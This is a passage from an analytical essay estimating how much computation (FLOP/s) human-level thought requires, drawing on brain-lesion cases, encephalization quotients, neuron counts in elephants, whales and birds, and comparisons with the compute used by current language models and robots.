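The amount of brain tissue lost is clearer in surgical cases. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had had this operation as children, and found that the networks in the remaining hemisphere were organized much as in other people's brains. These adults were functioning unusually well for people who have had the operation. Many children who have it are left with lasting difficulties with movement, language or learning, though the epilepsy itself causes some of those.

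At best, people with only one hemisphere show that about half a cortex can support human thought. That would halve the estimate to 5e14 FLOP/s, a small change when the plausible range for the whole brain runs from 1e13 to 1e17. These cases also don't show which parts of the cortex are unnecessary for thought, because the remaining hemisphere has its own sensory, motor and association areas.

The effect of losing brain tissue depends heavily on age. Zheng and Meister note that a small stroke in an adult's visual cortex can destroy sight in part of the visual field. The brain apparently has no spare copy of that tissue, though a young brain can reorganize after losing far more.

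### Does thinking use the senses' machinery?

A large subtraction is justified only if abstract thought makes little use of the brain areas that serve the senses and movement. Zheng and Meister's own account gives some reasons to doubt this. They suggest that nervous systems first evolved to steer animals towards food, and that human thinking is a kind of navigation through abstract ideas, using circuits that once only guided movement. Parts of the cerebellum, long known for controlling movement, connect with the prefrontal cortex and contribute to thinking.

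Memory champions also use the brain's navigation system deliberately. To memorise a long list of digits, they imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving an item at each place, then repeat the walk to recall the digits. They remember more this way, even though the task has nothing to do with places. It would be hard to remove the navigation system and leave this method of thinking intact.

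Jiang argues more broadly that brains have always evolved with bodies. Perception, planning and action developed as one loop, and he thinks much of what looks like mental complexity comes from the body and its surroundings. When an expert turns a face of a Rubik's cube, the decision is simple, and the fingers, sense of touch and mechanism of the cube handle the details. That part of his argument supports subtracting from the figure, because it implies that a machine without hands could leave out much fine control.

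The other evidence for subtracting sensory processing is that people can still reason after losing a sense or the use of their limbs. Someone who becomes blind as an adult can still do algebra, and people with almost complete paralysis have written books. Thinking therefore doesn't need a continuing supply of sensory data, but it may still need the brain tissue that processes that data. A blind person can still picture a triangle, for example, and may use visual areas to do it.

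The best candidates for leaving out are V1 and the other primary areas, which are closest to the senses and muscles. But V1 has only about 6% of the cortex's neurons, and all four primary areas together have at most about a quarter. Reducing the estimate tenfold would also require removing most of the association cortex, which people use for language, memory and planning.

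## Should the figure be corrected for body size?

*Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* lists a cow's brain at 445 grams and a chimpanzee's at 382. A sheep's brain is about 50% heavier than a rhesus monkey's. Yet cows and sheep don't seem smarter than apes and monkeys, and the usual explanation is that a large animal needs much of its brain to run its body. If that is also true of people, part of a whole-brain figure such as 1e15 FLOP/s is for running a body, which a computer doesn't have, and a forecaster could subtract that part.

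The size of the correction depends on the method. Subtracting the brain of an average mammal that weighs as much as a human lowers the figure by 14%. Scaling the human brain down to suit a much smaller body lowers it by a factor of 16 or more. Both methods use the same formula, but only subtraction makes sense for a machine.

### Why larger animals have larger brains

A larger animal has more skin to feel with and more muscle to control. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* repeats a common claim that it also needs more brain for breathing and for keeping its temperature steady. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (Willemet, 2013) gives some evidence for this. Larger mammals have larger spinal cords, which carry signals between the brain and the body. In 19 rodent species, brain size also follows fat-free body weight more closely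 than the weight of fat, which has few nerves. But Willemet thought running the body could explain growth only in the parts of the brain that serve it directly, and most of the extra tissue in large brains is in the cortex and cerebellum.

Larger sense organs may explain some of the growth in the cortex. A bigger eye can pick out finer detail, and the brain needs more neurons to use that detail. In primates, the number of neurons in the primary visual cortex rises faster than the number in the relay station that feeds it.

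Large animals also tend to have larger neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 3.7 million neurons per gram of an elephant's cortical grey matter, the part of the cortex that contains the neurons' cell bodies. A gram of human cortical grey matter has 21 million, and a gram of a mouse's has 122 million. An elephant's neuron, with its branches and the supporting cells around it, takes up about 6 times as much space as a person's and 33 times as much as a mouse's. A brain can therefore be much heavier without having more neurons.

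This seems to have happened in the parts of the elephant's brain outside the cortex and cerebellum, which include the centres that control breathing and heartbeat. These parts weigh 565 grams, compared with 118 grams in a person, but both species have about 0.7 billion neurons there. An elephant's body can be 75 times as heavy as a person's, so the similar neuron counts are fairly good evidence that a larger body doesn't need many more neurons to keep it alive.

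It is also possible that larger species really are more intelligent. In Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Carel van Schaik of the University of Zurich suggests that larger species live longer, so they have more time to benefit from being adaptable and are more likely to see their surroundings change. Willemet discusses the related idea that a longer life requires a larger cortex to store what the animal has learned.

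The correlation between brain and body size doesn't show which explanation is right. *Whatever you want* reports that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, but this doesn't mean that primates use 90% of their brains to run their bodies. The size of a house probably predicts the size of its kitchen quite well too, even though people use the kitchen to cook and not to run the house.

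*Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (Song, Heldstab and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the explanations statistically. Among primates, brain size strongly predicted body size, which the study used as a measure of the work of running a body. Brain size predicted measures of the senses, movement and cognition somewhat less strongly, with little difference among the three. The study concluded that brains and bodies tend to evolve together and that larger brains also do more bodily work, but that nobody can currently estimate how much each contributes. Forecasters therefore have no measured figure for bodily overhead to subtract and have to use a substitute.

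### Jerison's formula

The simplest way to allow for body size is to divide brain mass by body mass, but this ratio ranks small animals too high. They generally have large brains for their size, a pattern that Albrecht von Haller described in 1762. *A Review of Effects of Environment on Brain Size in Insects* gives the brain's share of body mass as 2% to 2.5% in people and 0.07% to 0.18% in elephants. The share is about 16% in insects, and *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives 10% for a shrew.

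In the 1960s and 1970s, Harry Jerison developed a better comparison, which sets each species against a typical mammal of the same weight. *The Brain of the Domestic Bos taurus*, a study of cattle brains, gives his formula, with both masses in grams:

expected brain mass = 0.12 × body mass^(2/3)

The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is the actual brain mass divided by the expected one. The power of 2/3 is how surface area grows with volume. If one animal is twice as long, tall and wide as another, it has eight times the weight and four times the skin, and the formula gives it four times the brain. For a person who weighs 65 kilograms and has a 1,350-gram brain:

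0.12 × 65,000^(2/3) = about 194 g

1,350 ÷ 194 = about 7

The elephant brain that Herculano-Houzel's group studied weighed 4,619 grams. The expected brain mass for a five-tonne elephant is about 3,500 grams, so its EQ is 1.3. Chimpanzees have an EQ of about 2.5 and cows 0.55, so EQ ranks the cow and the chimpanzee more believably than brain mass does.

The human EQ depends heavily on which animals are used as the baseline. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* puts it at seven compared with other mammals but only three compared with other primates. Willemet argued that each group of mammals has its own relationship between brain and body size, so no single expected brain size applies to all mammals. Dolan (2024), in *Humans are the exception*, reports newer research that also found the relationship less straightforward than biologists had assumed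 for a century.

EQ can also change when the brain doesn't. If a person's weight went from 65 to 130 kilograms, their EQ would fall from 7 to 4.4. In the study of pigs, day-old piglets had an EQ of 2.42, close to a chimpanzee's, and adults had 0.38, though pigs presumably don't lose most of their intelligence as they grow up. Jerison meant EQ for comparing species, so these examples misuse it. Using EQ to work out how much brain a person would need with a smaller body misuses it in the same way.

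### Subtracting the body or shrinking it

If all of the expected 194 grams is bodily overhead, subtracting it from 1,350 grams leaves 1,156 grams, or 86% of the brain. If computation is also proportional to brain mass, the estimate falls from 1e15 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s.

Suppose instead that intelligence depends on EQ, and imagine a person who weighs 1 kilogram. The formula gives an expected brain mass of 12 grams, so an EQ of 7 requires an 84-gram brain. That is one-sixteenth the mass of a real human brain, so the figure falls to about 6e13 FLOP/s.

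| Correction | Brain left, grams | FLOP/s, if the whole brain needs 1e15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 1e15 |
| Subtract an average mammal's brain | 1,156 | 8.6e14 |
| Subtract an average primate's brain | 900 | 6.7e14 |
| Same EQ, body of 1 kilogram | 84 | 6e13 |
| Same EQ, body of 1 gram | 0.84 | 6e11 |
| Same EQ, no body | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the problem with shrinking the body. A program has no body, so holding EQ fixed implies that it could think as well as a person while doing no computation. The formula comes from real mammals and shouldn't be applied to a body of zero mass, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about a program.

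The method already goes wrong at 1 kilogram. Because the formula multiplies, shrinking the body shrinks the whole brain in proportion, including the 1,156 grams that people have beyond the average mammal. This treats every gram of brain as serving the body, but doing algebra or planning a journey doesn't take less work for a smaller person. If we subtract instead, the overhead for the body falls to zero as the body shrinks, and the rest of the brain stays the same.

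A smaller exponent would reduce the problem but not solve it. Researchers have tried to measure how much extra brain a larger body needs at the same level of intelligence by comparing males and females in primate species where one sex is much larger. If the sexes are equally intelligent, the difference in their brain sizes should be due to their bodies. This method gives an exponent of about 0.27 instead of 0.67. Reducing body mass from 65 kilograms to 1 would then shrink the brain only threefold, to about 440 grams, but brain mass would still approach zero as body mass did.

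The 194-gram estimate of the overhead of running the body is probably too high, because it is the entire brain of an average mammal, and mammals also learn, remember places and find food. Using primates as the baseline makes the overestimate larger. An EQ of 3 implies an expected brain of 450 grams, a third of the actual human brain, and a primate with a brain that size would do a lot of thinking with it.

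Correcting for body size could also subtract the same tissue twice. The areas of cortex that handle touch and control the muscles are part of the brain tissue a body needs. A forecaster who has already removed them as sensory and motor processing shouldn't also subtract the full 194 grams.

Using subtraction to rank animals is also a problem, because it leaves a five-tonne elephant with about 1,100 grams of brain, nearly the same as a person. The study of pigs lists a lighter elephant, with a 3,185-kilogram body and a 4,927-gram brain, which subtraction leaves with about 2,300 grams, twice as much as a person. Either elephants are far more intelligent than they seem, or a gram of elephant brain contributes less to intelligence than a gram of human brain.

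### Testing the measures on primates

Whether to use EQ in these estimates depends partly on whether it predicts how well animals think. *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others* (Deaner et al., 2006) combined the results of many experiments on primates, covering nine kinds of task on which species differed. Some genera (groups of closely related species) did better overall than others, and the great apes did best. No genus did especially well on particular tasks, so the results don't suggest that each kind of primate is good only at the tasks that suit its way of life.

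Deaner and his colleagues then compared eight measures of brain size to see which best predicted the overall scores. According to Grand Valley State University, where Deaner worked, the sizes of the whole brain and the neocortex (most of the cortex) were good predictors, but the measures that corrected for body size were not. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* says that other primate studies consistently agree, though it also lists the neocortex's size relative to the rest of the brain as a good predictor.

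Capuchin monkeys and gorillas are the standard example. Capuchins have the higher encephalization quotient (EQ) because they are small, but gorillas do better on tests of cognition.

Deaner thought that "completely controlling for body size is almost certainly a mistake", but that some correction is probably necessary. Men have larger brains than women on average, yet there is no consistent difference in IQ. He also found it hard to imagine that elephants and whales are smarter than people.

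Willemet used the same scores to check whether EQ predicts anything that brain size doesn't. Primates that scored higher than their brain size predicted also tended to have larger brains for their bodies, with a correlation of 0.4. That correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but a correction for body size might still help.

All of this evidence has two weaknesses. First, it comes only from primates, whose brains follow much the same plan. Heavier primate brains generally have proportionally more neurons, so the experiments can't separate the effect of mass from the effect of neuron count. Second, some researchers have pointed out that fish do as well as primates on certain tests, which would suggest that those tests don't measure anything that requires a large brain. Song's group rejects that argument but finds that primate cognition evolved closely together with the senses and movement,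 which makes it hard to attribute brain size to cognition alone.

Extinct humans provide another test of absolute size. In *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026) describe a species that lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago. Its brain was between 465 and 610 millilitres, or about 35% to 45% the size of ours, but its frontal lobe was shaped more like a modern human's than an ape's. They argue that *Homo naledi* carried its dead deep into a dark cave, which may have required fire for light. Other researchers dispute the further claim that *Homo naledi* dug graves.

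If *Homo naledi* thought much as we do, then 3.5e14 to 4.5e14 FLOP/s would be enough for something close to human thought, at the same rate per gram. That is a large assumption, since the evidence is bones found in a cave. Even if it is right, it reduces the figure only two- or threefold, much less than the 16-fold reduction from shrinking the body.

### The elephant's neurons

Neuron counts, unlike brain weight, might explain why elephants don't outthink us. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant and counted the cell nuclei. The brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex was more than twice as heavy as a human cortex but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

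Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant had 45. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that the extra neurons handle signals from the trunk, or from calls too low for people to hear.

The researchers take the result as support for the idea that people are more intelligent than elephants because they have more neurons in the cortex. The number of cortical neurons does fit better than brain mass. But the group had earlier proposed that the best predictor was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, and elephants have 256 billion of those to our 85 billion. Although there are good reasons to give the cerebellum's tiny cells less weight, the elephant data refuted the original version of the idea, so they are only modest support for the revised one.

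It also isn't clear that an elephant's cortex does less arithmetic than ours. At the same FLOP/s per cortical neuron, it would need 3.4e14 FLOP/s, a third of the human figure. But estimates built from the brain's parts put most of the arithmetic at synapses, and large neurons with long branches have room for more synapses. If a gram of elephant cortex has as many synapses as a gram of human cortex, and synapses in both receive spikes equally often, the elephant's cortex would need about 2.3e15 FLOP/s, more than twice the human figure.

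So the number of cortical neurons could be a good guide to an animal's intelligence but a poor guide to how much arithmetic its brain does. We would need a count of synapses in elephants to settle this. Until then, it's risky to assume that a measure that ranks animals' intelligence well is also the right one for estimating a brain's FLOP/s.

### Too many neurons in whales?

Whales could be a bigger problem for the cortical-neuron view. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used stereology, which samples intact tissue, to count neurons in the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin. It reported that this species has more neurons in its neocortex than any other mammal studied, with an estimated total of over 37 billion, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex. Similar studies gave 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and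 13 billion for the minke whale.

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) disputes these counts. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, reports neuron counts from the dissolved brains of artiodactyls, the group of hoofed mammals that includes cattle and pigs and from which whales evolved. Their cortex is highly folded but has few neurons. Species in the same order usually share the same relationship between the cortex's mass and its number of neurons. If whales follow the artiodactyl pattern, a pilot whale has only about 3 billion cortical neurons, fewer than an elephant.

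The two figures for the pilot whale's cortex, 37 billion neurons and 3 billion, differ by a factor of 12, far more than figures for the human brain do. The pilot whale's cortex is about twice as large as ours, so 37 billion neurons would give it a slightly higher neuron density than a human cortex. Three billion would give it less than a tenth of the human density. For comparison, the elephant's cortex has about a seventh of the human density.

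That makes 37 billion look surprising for a large animal that isn't a primate. But 3 billion is a prediction from other species, while the stereologists examined pilot whale brains. Whales also live very differently from cattle, and their brains may have changed in the 50 million years since they took to the water. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* suggests that even among toothed whales, neuron density varies with how deep a species dives. The paper estimates most of its totals by multiplying the cortex's thickness, area and neuron density, so an error in any of these causes a proportional error in the total.

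The dispute matters because, as the minke whale paper accepts, the high counts, if correct, would make whales exceptional and contradict the hypothesis that cortical neurons are the most direct predictor of cognitive ability. Pilot whales may be more intelligent than we realise, since it's hard to test an animal that lives in the open sea and has no hands. But a measure has little predictive value if we have to defend it by appealing to undetected intelligence.

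### How many FLOP/s would a raven need?

Birds are the best evidence that a small brain can do a lot. *Birds Have Primate-like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports neuron counts from the dissolved brains of 28 bird species. A raven had 2.2 billion neurons in a 14-gram brain. About 1.2 billion of them were in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that does much of what the cortex does in mammals. A blue-and-yellow macaw had 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, more than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex, although the monkey's brain is about four times as heavy.

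Ravens have done about as well as great apes on some tests of planning and tool use. Jerison's formula doesn't predict this. For a 1.2-kilogram raven, it gives an expected brain mass of 13.5 grams and an EQ of about 1, the same as a cat's. The test is slightly unfair because the formula describes mammals, but absolute brain mass is an even worse predictor, since a raven's brain weighs only about 14 grams.

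We can put the raven's neurons through the same formula that people use for the human brain, with the inputs Carlsmith used for spikes and arithmetic:

Low: 2.2e9 neurons × 1,000 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 2.2e11 FLOP/s

High: 2.2e9 neurons × 10,000 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 2.2e15 FLOP/s

If a human brain needs 1e15 FLOP/s, a raven's brain needs a fortieth of that at the same rate per neuron, which is 2.5e13 FLOP/s. An RTX 5090 graphics card is rated at about four times the raven's figure. That figure may be too high, because a raven's tightly packed neurons have less room for branches and may each have fewer synapses than a mammal's.

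The table compares species by cortical neuron count alone, using the pallium for birds. It assumes that each of these neurons needs as much computation as a human cortical neuron.

| Animal | Cortical or pallial neurons | FLOP/s, if a human needs 1e15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot whale, stereology | 37 billion | 2.3e15 |
| Human | 16.3 billion | 1e15 |
| Gorilla | 8 billion | 5e14 |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 3.4e14 |
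| Pilot whale, predicted | 3 billion | 1.8e14 |
| Macaw | 1.9 billion | 1.2e14 |
| Raven | 1.2 billion | 7e13 |

If these rates are roughly right, 2.5e13 to 7e13 FLOP/s is enough for everything a raven does, including flying, seeing and remembering where it hid its food. Ravens also solve problems flexibly, which suggests that this ability doesn't require a brain as large as an ape's. Human thinking may still need more computation, because ravens don't write software or review scientific papers, and nobody knows whether a raven's brain could do so with better wiring.

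We can also use the raven to check the 84-gram brain that we got by shrinking a person to 1 kilogram. If that brain had the same mix and density of neurons as a normal human brain, its cortex would have about 1 billion neurons, slightly fewer than a raven's pallium. Holding EQ fixed therefore implies that a 1-kilogram animal with about as many cortical neurons as a raven has pallial neurons would think like a person. Ravens also weigh about a kilogram, but they don't think like people.

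The number of cortical neurons doesn't fully explain the differences between people and other animals either. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* notes that gorillas and orangutans have about half as many as we do. That gap is a single doubling of computing power, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate for humans. Adults who lost one hemisphere in childhood also have roughly half the usual number, and some can talk, read and hold jobs. Gorillas can't learn to do these things, so the difference must lie largely in how the neurons are connected and what they can learn, which none of these counts measure.

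## What does the computation used by current AI systems show?

Researchers can now use language models to check the brain estimates, which was not possible when Moravec and Kurzweil were writing. The models do some of the mental work that people do, and anyone can estimate how much arithmetic a model uses if its developer publishes its size.

### The cost of a token

A language model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, that it reads or writes. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral launched in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active at a time. Most of the inactive parameters are in small networks called experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts and uses four for each token, plus one that is always on.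 The article gives the number of active parameters as 52 billion, but the difference is too small to matter here.

49 billion parameters × 2 FLOP = about 1e11 FLOP per token

1e11 FLOP × 50 tokens per second = 5e12 FLOP/s

Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 1e15 FLOP/s, is 200 times what Mistral Large 4 needs at an assumed 50 tokens a second. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* wrote 939 tokens a second in July 2026. At that speed, Mistral Large 4 would need 9e13 FLOP/s, still less than a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. At the pace of human speech, about 3 tokens a second, it would need 3e11 FLOP/s.

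The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, where attention handles 8,000 numbers per token in each layer, attention takes about 1.9 million FLOP (4 × 60 × 8,000) for every earlier token. After 10,000 tokens, this adds about a fifth to the 1e11 FLOP for the parameters. After a million tokens, the most that Mistral Large 4 accepts, it would add nearly 2e12 FLOP, about 20 times as much as the parameters take. Many models use forms of attention that need less computation, but the amount attention adds clearly isn't always small.

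The 5e12 FLOP/s figure also covers only writing. A model can read many tokens at once, so if Mistral Large 4 read a 100,000-token book in 10 seconds, it would use at least 1e15 FLOP/s. A person would need about five hours to read the same book.

Comparing the total computation for a task is therefore often fairer. Coding agents, which are language models that run programs and edit files by themselves, commonly process millions of tokens per task. A million tokens take about 1e17 FLOP, as much as a 1e15 FLOP/s brain uses in 100 seconds. At that rate, a programmer's brain uses as much computation in an hour as a model uses for 36 million tokens.

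### What 5e12 FLOP/s can do

Carlsmith's examples of human-level tasks include writing working code for a hard software problem within an hour. Mistral Large 4 can do some work of this kind. Mistral reports that the preview version solved 93% of the 40 security-competition exercises in Cybench. The version released at the end of October completed 41% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks. It scored 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. That was the highest score among the open models Mistral lists.

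Those are the developer's own reports. In independent tests, the preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind several Chinese open models (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

The model shows that some skilled work takes much less than 1e15 FLOP/s. It can't do everything a person can, so it doesn't show that 5e12 is enough for human-level cognition, but its failures don't show that 5e12 is too little. Between the preview and the release, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks, and its Terminal-Bench score rose from 28% to 41% while it wrote 30% fewer tokens. The model stayed the same size, so it improved without doing more arithmetic per token. Nobody knows how much further training could improve a model of this size.

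The best closed models are stronger than Mistral Large 4. In blind comparisons of coding answers, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to it 78% of the time. Outsiders can't tell how much of the advantage comes from extra computation, because the developers keep the sizes of closed models secret. A model writing 50 tokens a second would need 10 trillion active parameters to use 1e15 FLOP/s, which is 200 times as many as Mistral Large 4 has.

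Tests also cover only part of what people do. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge. It doesn't test whether a model can learn a job over several months or cook a meal. Several older tests of mathematics and science are now on a list of legacy evaluations, presumably because the leading models all did so well that the tests no longer distinguished them.

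People disagree even about how to rank a program against an animal. In 2022 Jacob Cannell compared a cat with VPT, a network OpenAI trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. An organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI replied that cats deal with a far more varied world and VPT might only have memorised common strategies. Cannell withdrew his claim that VPT played as well as expert humans, but he still thought a cat could never learn the long sequence of steps VPT uses to find diamonds.

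### How much do the senses add?

Some models handle only text, while others also take in pictures, video or readings from a robot. Comparing them is a more direct test of how much computation the senses need than estimating how much a brain would need without some of its areas.

The part of Mistral Large 4 that turns images into tokens has 1.6 billion parameters, about 3% of the model's active parameters and 0.15% of its total. Leaving it out would save very little computation, because the same main network processes both words and images. This agrees with the evidence that excluding the brain areas closest to the senses doesn't much reduce the estimate of the brain's computation.

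But pictures also have to pass through the main network, and a continuous stream of them can take a lot of arithmetic. An essay by mithils3, in *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, makes this argument in its most extreme form. It treats each eye as a camera that records 8K video at 60 frames a second, then counts tokens by the rules Google uses to charge for its Gemini models. Google cuts a large image into tiles of 768 × 768 pixels and counts each as 258 tokens. An 8K frame takes 60 tiles:

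60 tiles × 258 tokens × 60 frames per second × 2 eyes = about 1.9 million tokens per second

At $2 per million tokens, processing what one person sees in a waking day would cost $220,000. Google said in 2026 that it processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, which by this count would be enough for the vision of only 650 people.

The table converts the essay's token rates into FLOP/s, assuming that every token goes through a network the size of Mistral Large 4.

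| Activity | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 32 | 3e12 |
| Writing text | 50 | 5e12 |
| Video at one frame a second, low detail | 258 | 2.6e13 |
| Touch, with a camera inside each of ten fingertips | 1.1 million | 1.1e17 |
| Vision, two 8K cameras at 60 frames a second | 1.9 million | 1.9e17 |

Processing even crude video takes five times as much arithmetic as writing text, so sensory input can easily account for most of the computation needed to run a model that takes in video continuously. The figure in the last row is 190 times Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain.

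That comparison is a good reason to doubt that seeing as well as a person takes 1.9 million full-sized tokens a second. The essay starts from the billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cells take in, but only about 1e7 bits a second per eye reach the brain. The signals from both eyes come to about 10 bits for each of the 1.9 million tokens, and the model would use 1e11 FLOP per token. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical at 60 a second, so a sensible program would not analyse the whole scene from scratch every time.

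mithils3 anticipates part of this objection. Tesla's cars drive in heavy traffic with eight cameras of roughly one megapixel, but the essay replies that this took billions of miles of training video and works only on roads, which people have designed to be easy to read. When the robot maker Figure moved its humanoids into real kitchens, it doubled the cameras' frame rate and added cameras to the palms. As for the finding that people act on only about 10 bits a second, the essay points out that this measures output and says nothing about the cost of input.

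Working robots use far less computation than the essay's method suggests. Figure's 2025 Helix system has a 7-billion-parameter network that interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and an 80-million-parameter network that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. If the larger network processes 500 tokens each time, it needs about 6e13 FLOP/s. The essay's estimate of 3 million tokens a second for a humanoid would require 3e17 FLOP/s at Mistral Large 4's computation per token. Meta's video network V-JEPA 2, which can plan a robot arm's movements, has only about 1.2 billion parameters. These systems show that a small network can handle useful seeing and moving while a larger one does the slower processing, but they are much clumsier than people, so they don't show how little computation skilled movement needs.

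### Why a fast enough chip may still be too slow

The RTX 5090 graphics card is rated at about 20 times the computing speed that Mistral Large 4 needs to write 50 tokens a second. But even at 4 bits per parameter, the model needs about 525 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 17 of the cards to hold it. The examples in Mistral's instructions use eight graphics processors, according to news.at.

More memory alone would not fix the problem, because the chip also has to move the parameters from memory to its arithmetic units. For each token, it has to move 49 billion parameters, or about 25 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The RTX 4090 can move about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so even with unlimited memory it could generate at most 40 tokens a second for one user. At that rate it would do 4e12 FLOP/s, or 5% of its rated speed, because its arithmetic units would spend most of their time waiting for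 data. Data centres reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that each parameter they fetch is used for several tokens. A single artificial mind thinking one thought at a time could not do this as easily.

A brain stores the strength of a synapse in the synapse itself, where the signal arrives, so it has no separate memory to fetch from. Most pairs of neurons also have no connection, and most synapses receive no spike at a given moment. Graphics cards are fastest when multiplying full grids of numbers. When most entries are zero, they can easily lose more time searching for the useful ones than they save by skipping the rest.

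### Is 1e14 FLOP/s a generous bound?

Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that 1e14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming programmers had spent a few years making the AI efficient. He started from 1e13 to 1e14 spikes arriving at synapses each second and allowed 1 FLOP for each. One model of cortical neurons that he finds plausible uses little more than logical ANDs and ORs, which might take less than 1 FLOP per spike.

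He then argues that a program should need perhaps 100 times less than that, because it can do the brain's job without imitating neurons. He admits he doesn't justify the factor of 100. His best illustration is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's almost perfect imitation of it was hard to run even on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations played the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

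Cannell accepted 1e14 synaptic events a second as a reasonable estimate but said that a graphics card could not process them at its rated speed. At least 90% of the possible local connections in the cortex are absent, so a matrix of all the possible connections would have 1e15 entries, mostly zeros. Updating it 100 times a second would take 1e17 FLOP/s. A program that stored only the real synapses would fetch about a byte for every operation, or 1e14 bytes a second, which would take the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

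Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't hold nearly that much information. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a 2022 language model, which fits into about 1e10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second. One commenter objected that Byrnes needs to prove, not assume, that a 2022 model already stored everything human-level language requires. Cannell also argued that compressed knowledge is inefficient to use, so a fast program may need far more memory than the compressed information takes up.

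Mistral Large 4 offers some evidence for both sides. Its 525 gigabytes are about 50 times Byrnes's figure, although it covers more than 160 languages and many more facts than any person knows. But it uses less than 5% of its parameters for each token. Byrnes had suggested that most of what a person remembers is also inactive at any moment, which would explain why people sometimes need a hint to recall something.

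Cannell is right if the goal is to run the brain's own wiring on a graphics card. Byrnes's bound is for a different program that does the same job. Nobody has written that program, so his bound is a reasonable guess about future software. The researcher known as davidad also objected, telling Byrnes that each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP a second, mostly to model how the cell changes as it learns. That would raise the total to 1e17 FLOP a second.

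### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

In large computers, moving data often costs more than doing arithmetic with it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains with computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). To measure this for a computer, testers time how quickly it can explore a huge random network by following the links between points. For the brain, AI Impacts treats each synapse as a link and each arriving spike as one trip along it:

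1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS

In November 2014, the highest-scoring computer was the American supercomputer Sequoia. Its score of 2.3e13 was just above the bottom of the range, although its rated speed of about 2e16 FLOP/s was 20 times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. A computer could therefore have plenty of arithmetic capacity but too little communication capacity.

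The comparison assumes that following a link takes as much work as delivering a spike. The networks also differ, since each neuron has thousands of connections and each point in the test network has about 32. If most of the brain's connections are short, a computer should handle its traffic more easily than traffic over random links.

AI Impacts describes this method as a relatively independent check on estimates based on arithmetic, but its brain estimate isn't independent because it comes from multiplying the same synapse counts and firing rates. At 1 FLOP per spike, the two methods give exactly the same number. The check does add a more demanding measurement of the computers.

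Matching the brain's TEPS would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. AI Impacts expected this to fall below $100 an hour within 7 to 14 years. Mistral Large 4, writing 50 tokens a second, costs about 38 cents an hour at its preview price, but it isn't simulating a brain's connections, so its price doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

### The cost of a lifetime's learning

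The simplest estimate of the cost of training a mind is to count all the computation a brain does while it grows up and learns:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds (about 32 years) = 1e24 FLOP

Large training runs have already used more computation than a human lifetime. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training Large 4 took about two months, and Mistral says it used 3,800 chips. If each chip sustained 470 TFLOPS, as the chips that trained the Beam model did, the training run used about 9e24 FLOP, or nine human lifetimes of computation.

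That is enough to train on about 32 trillion tokens, by the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Someone who listened to speech nonstop for 1e9 seconds would hear about 3 billion. The model used nine times a person's computation but 10,000 times as much language. People also get information from seeing and acting, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution, so the lifetime figure leaves out part of what made them capable.

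Training also makes up a much larger share of total computation for a model than for a brain. A 20-year-old engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it will do in the next year of work, while training Mistral Large 4 took as much computation as running one copy for about 60,000 years.

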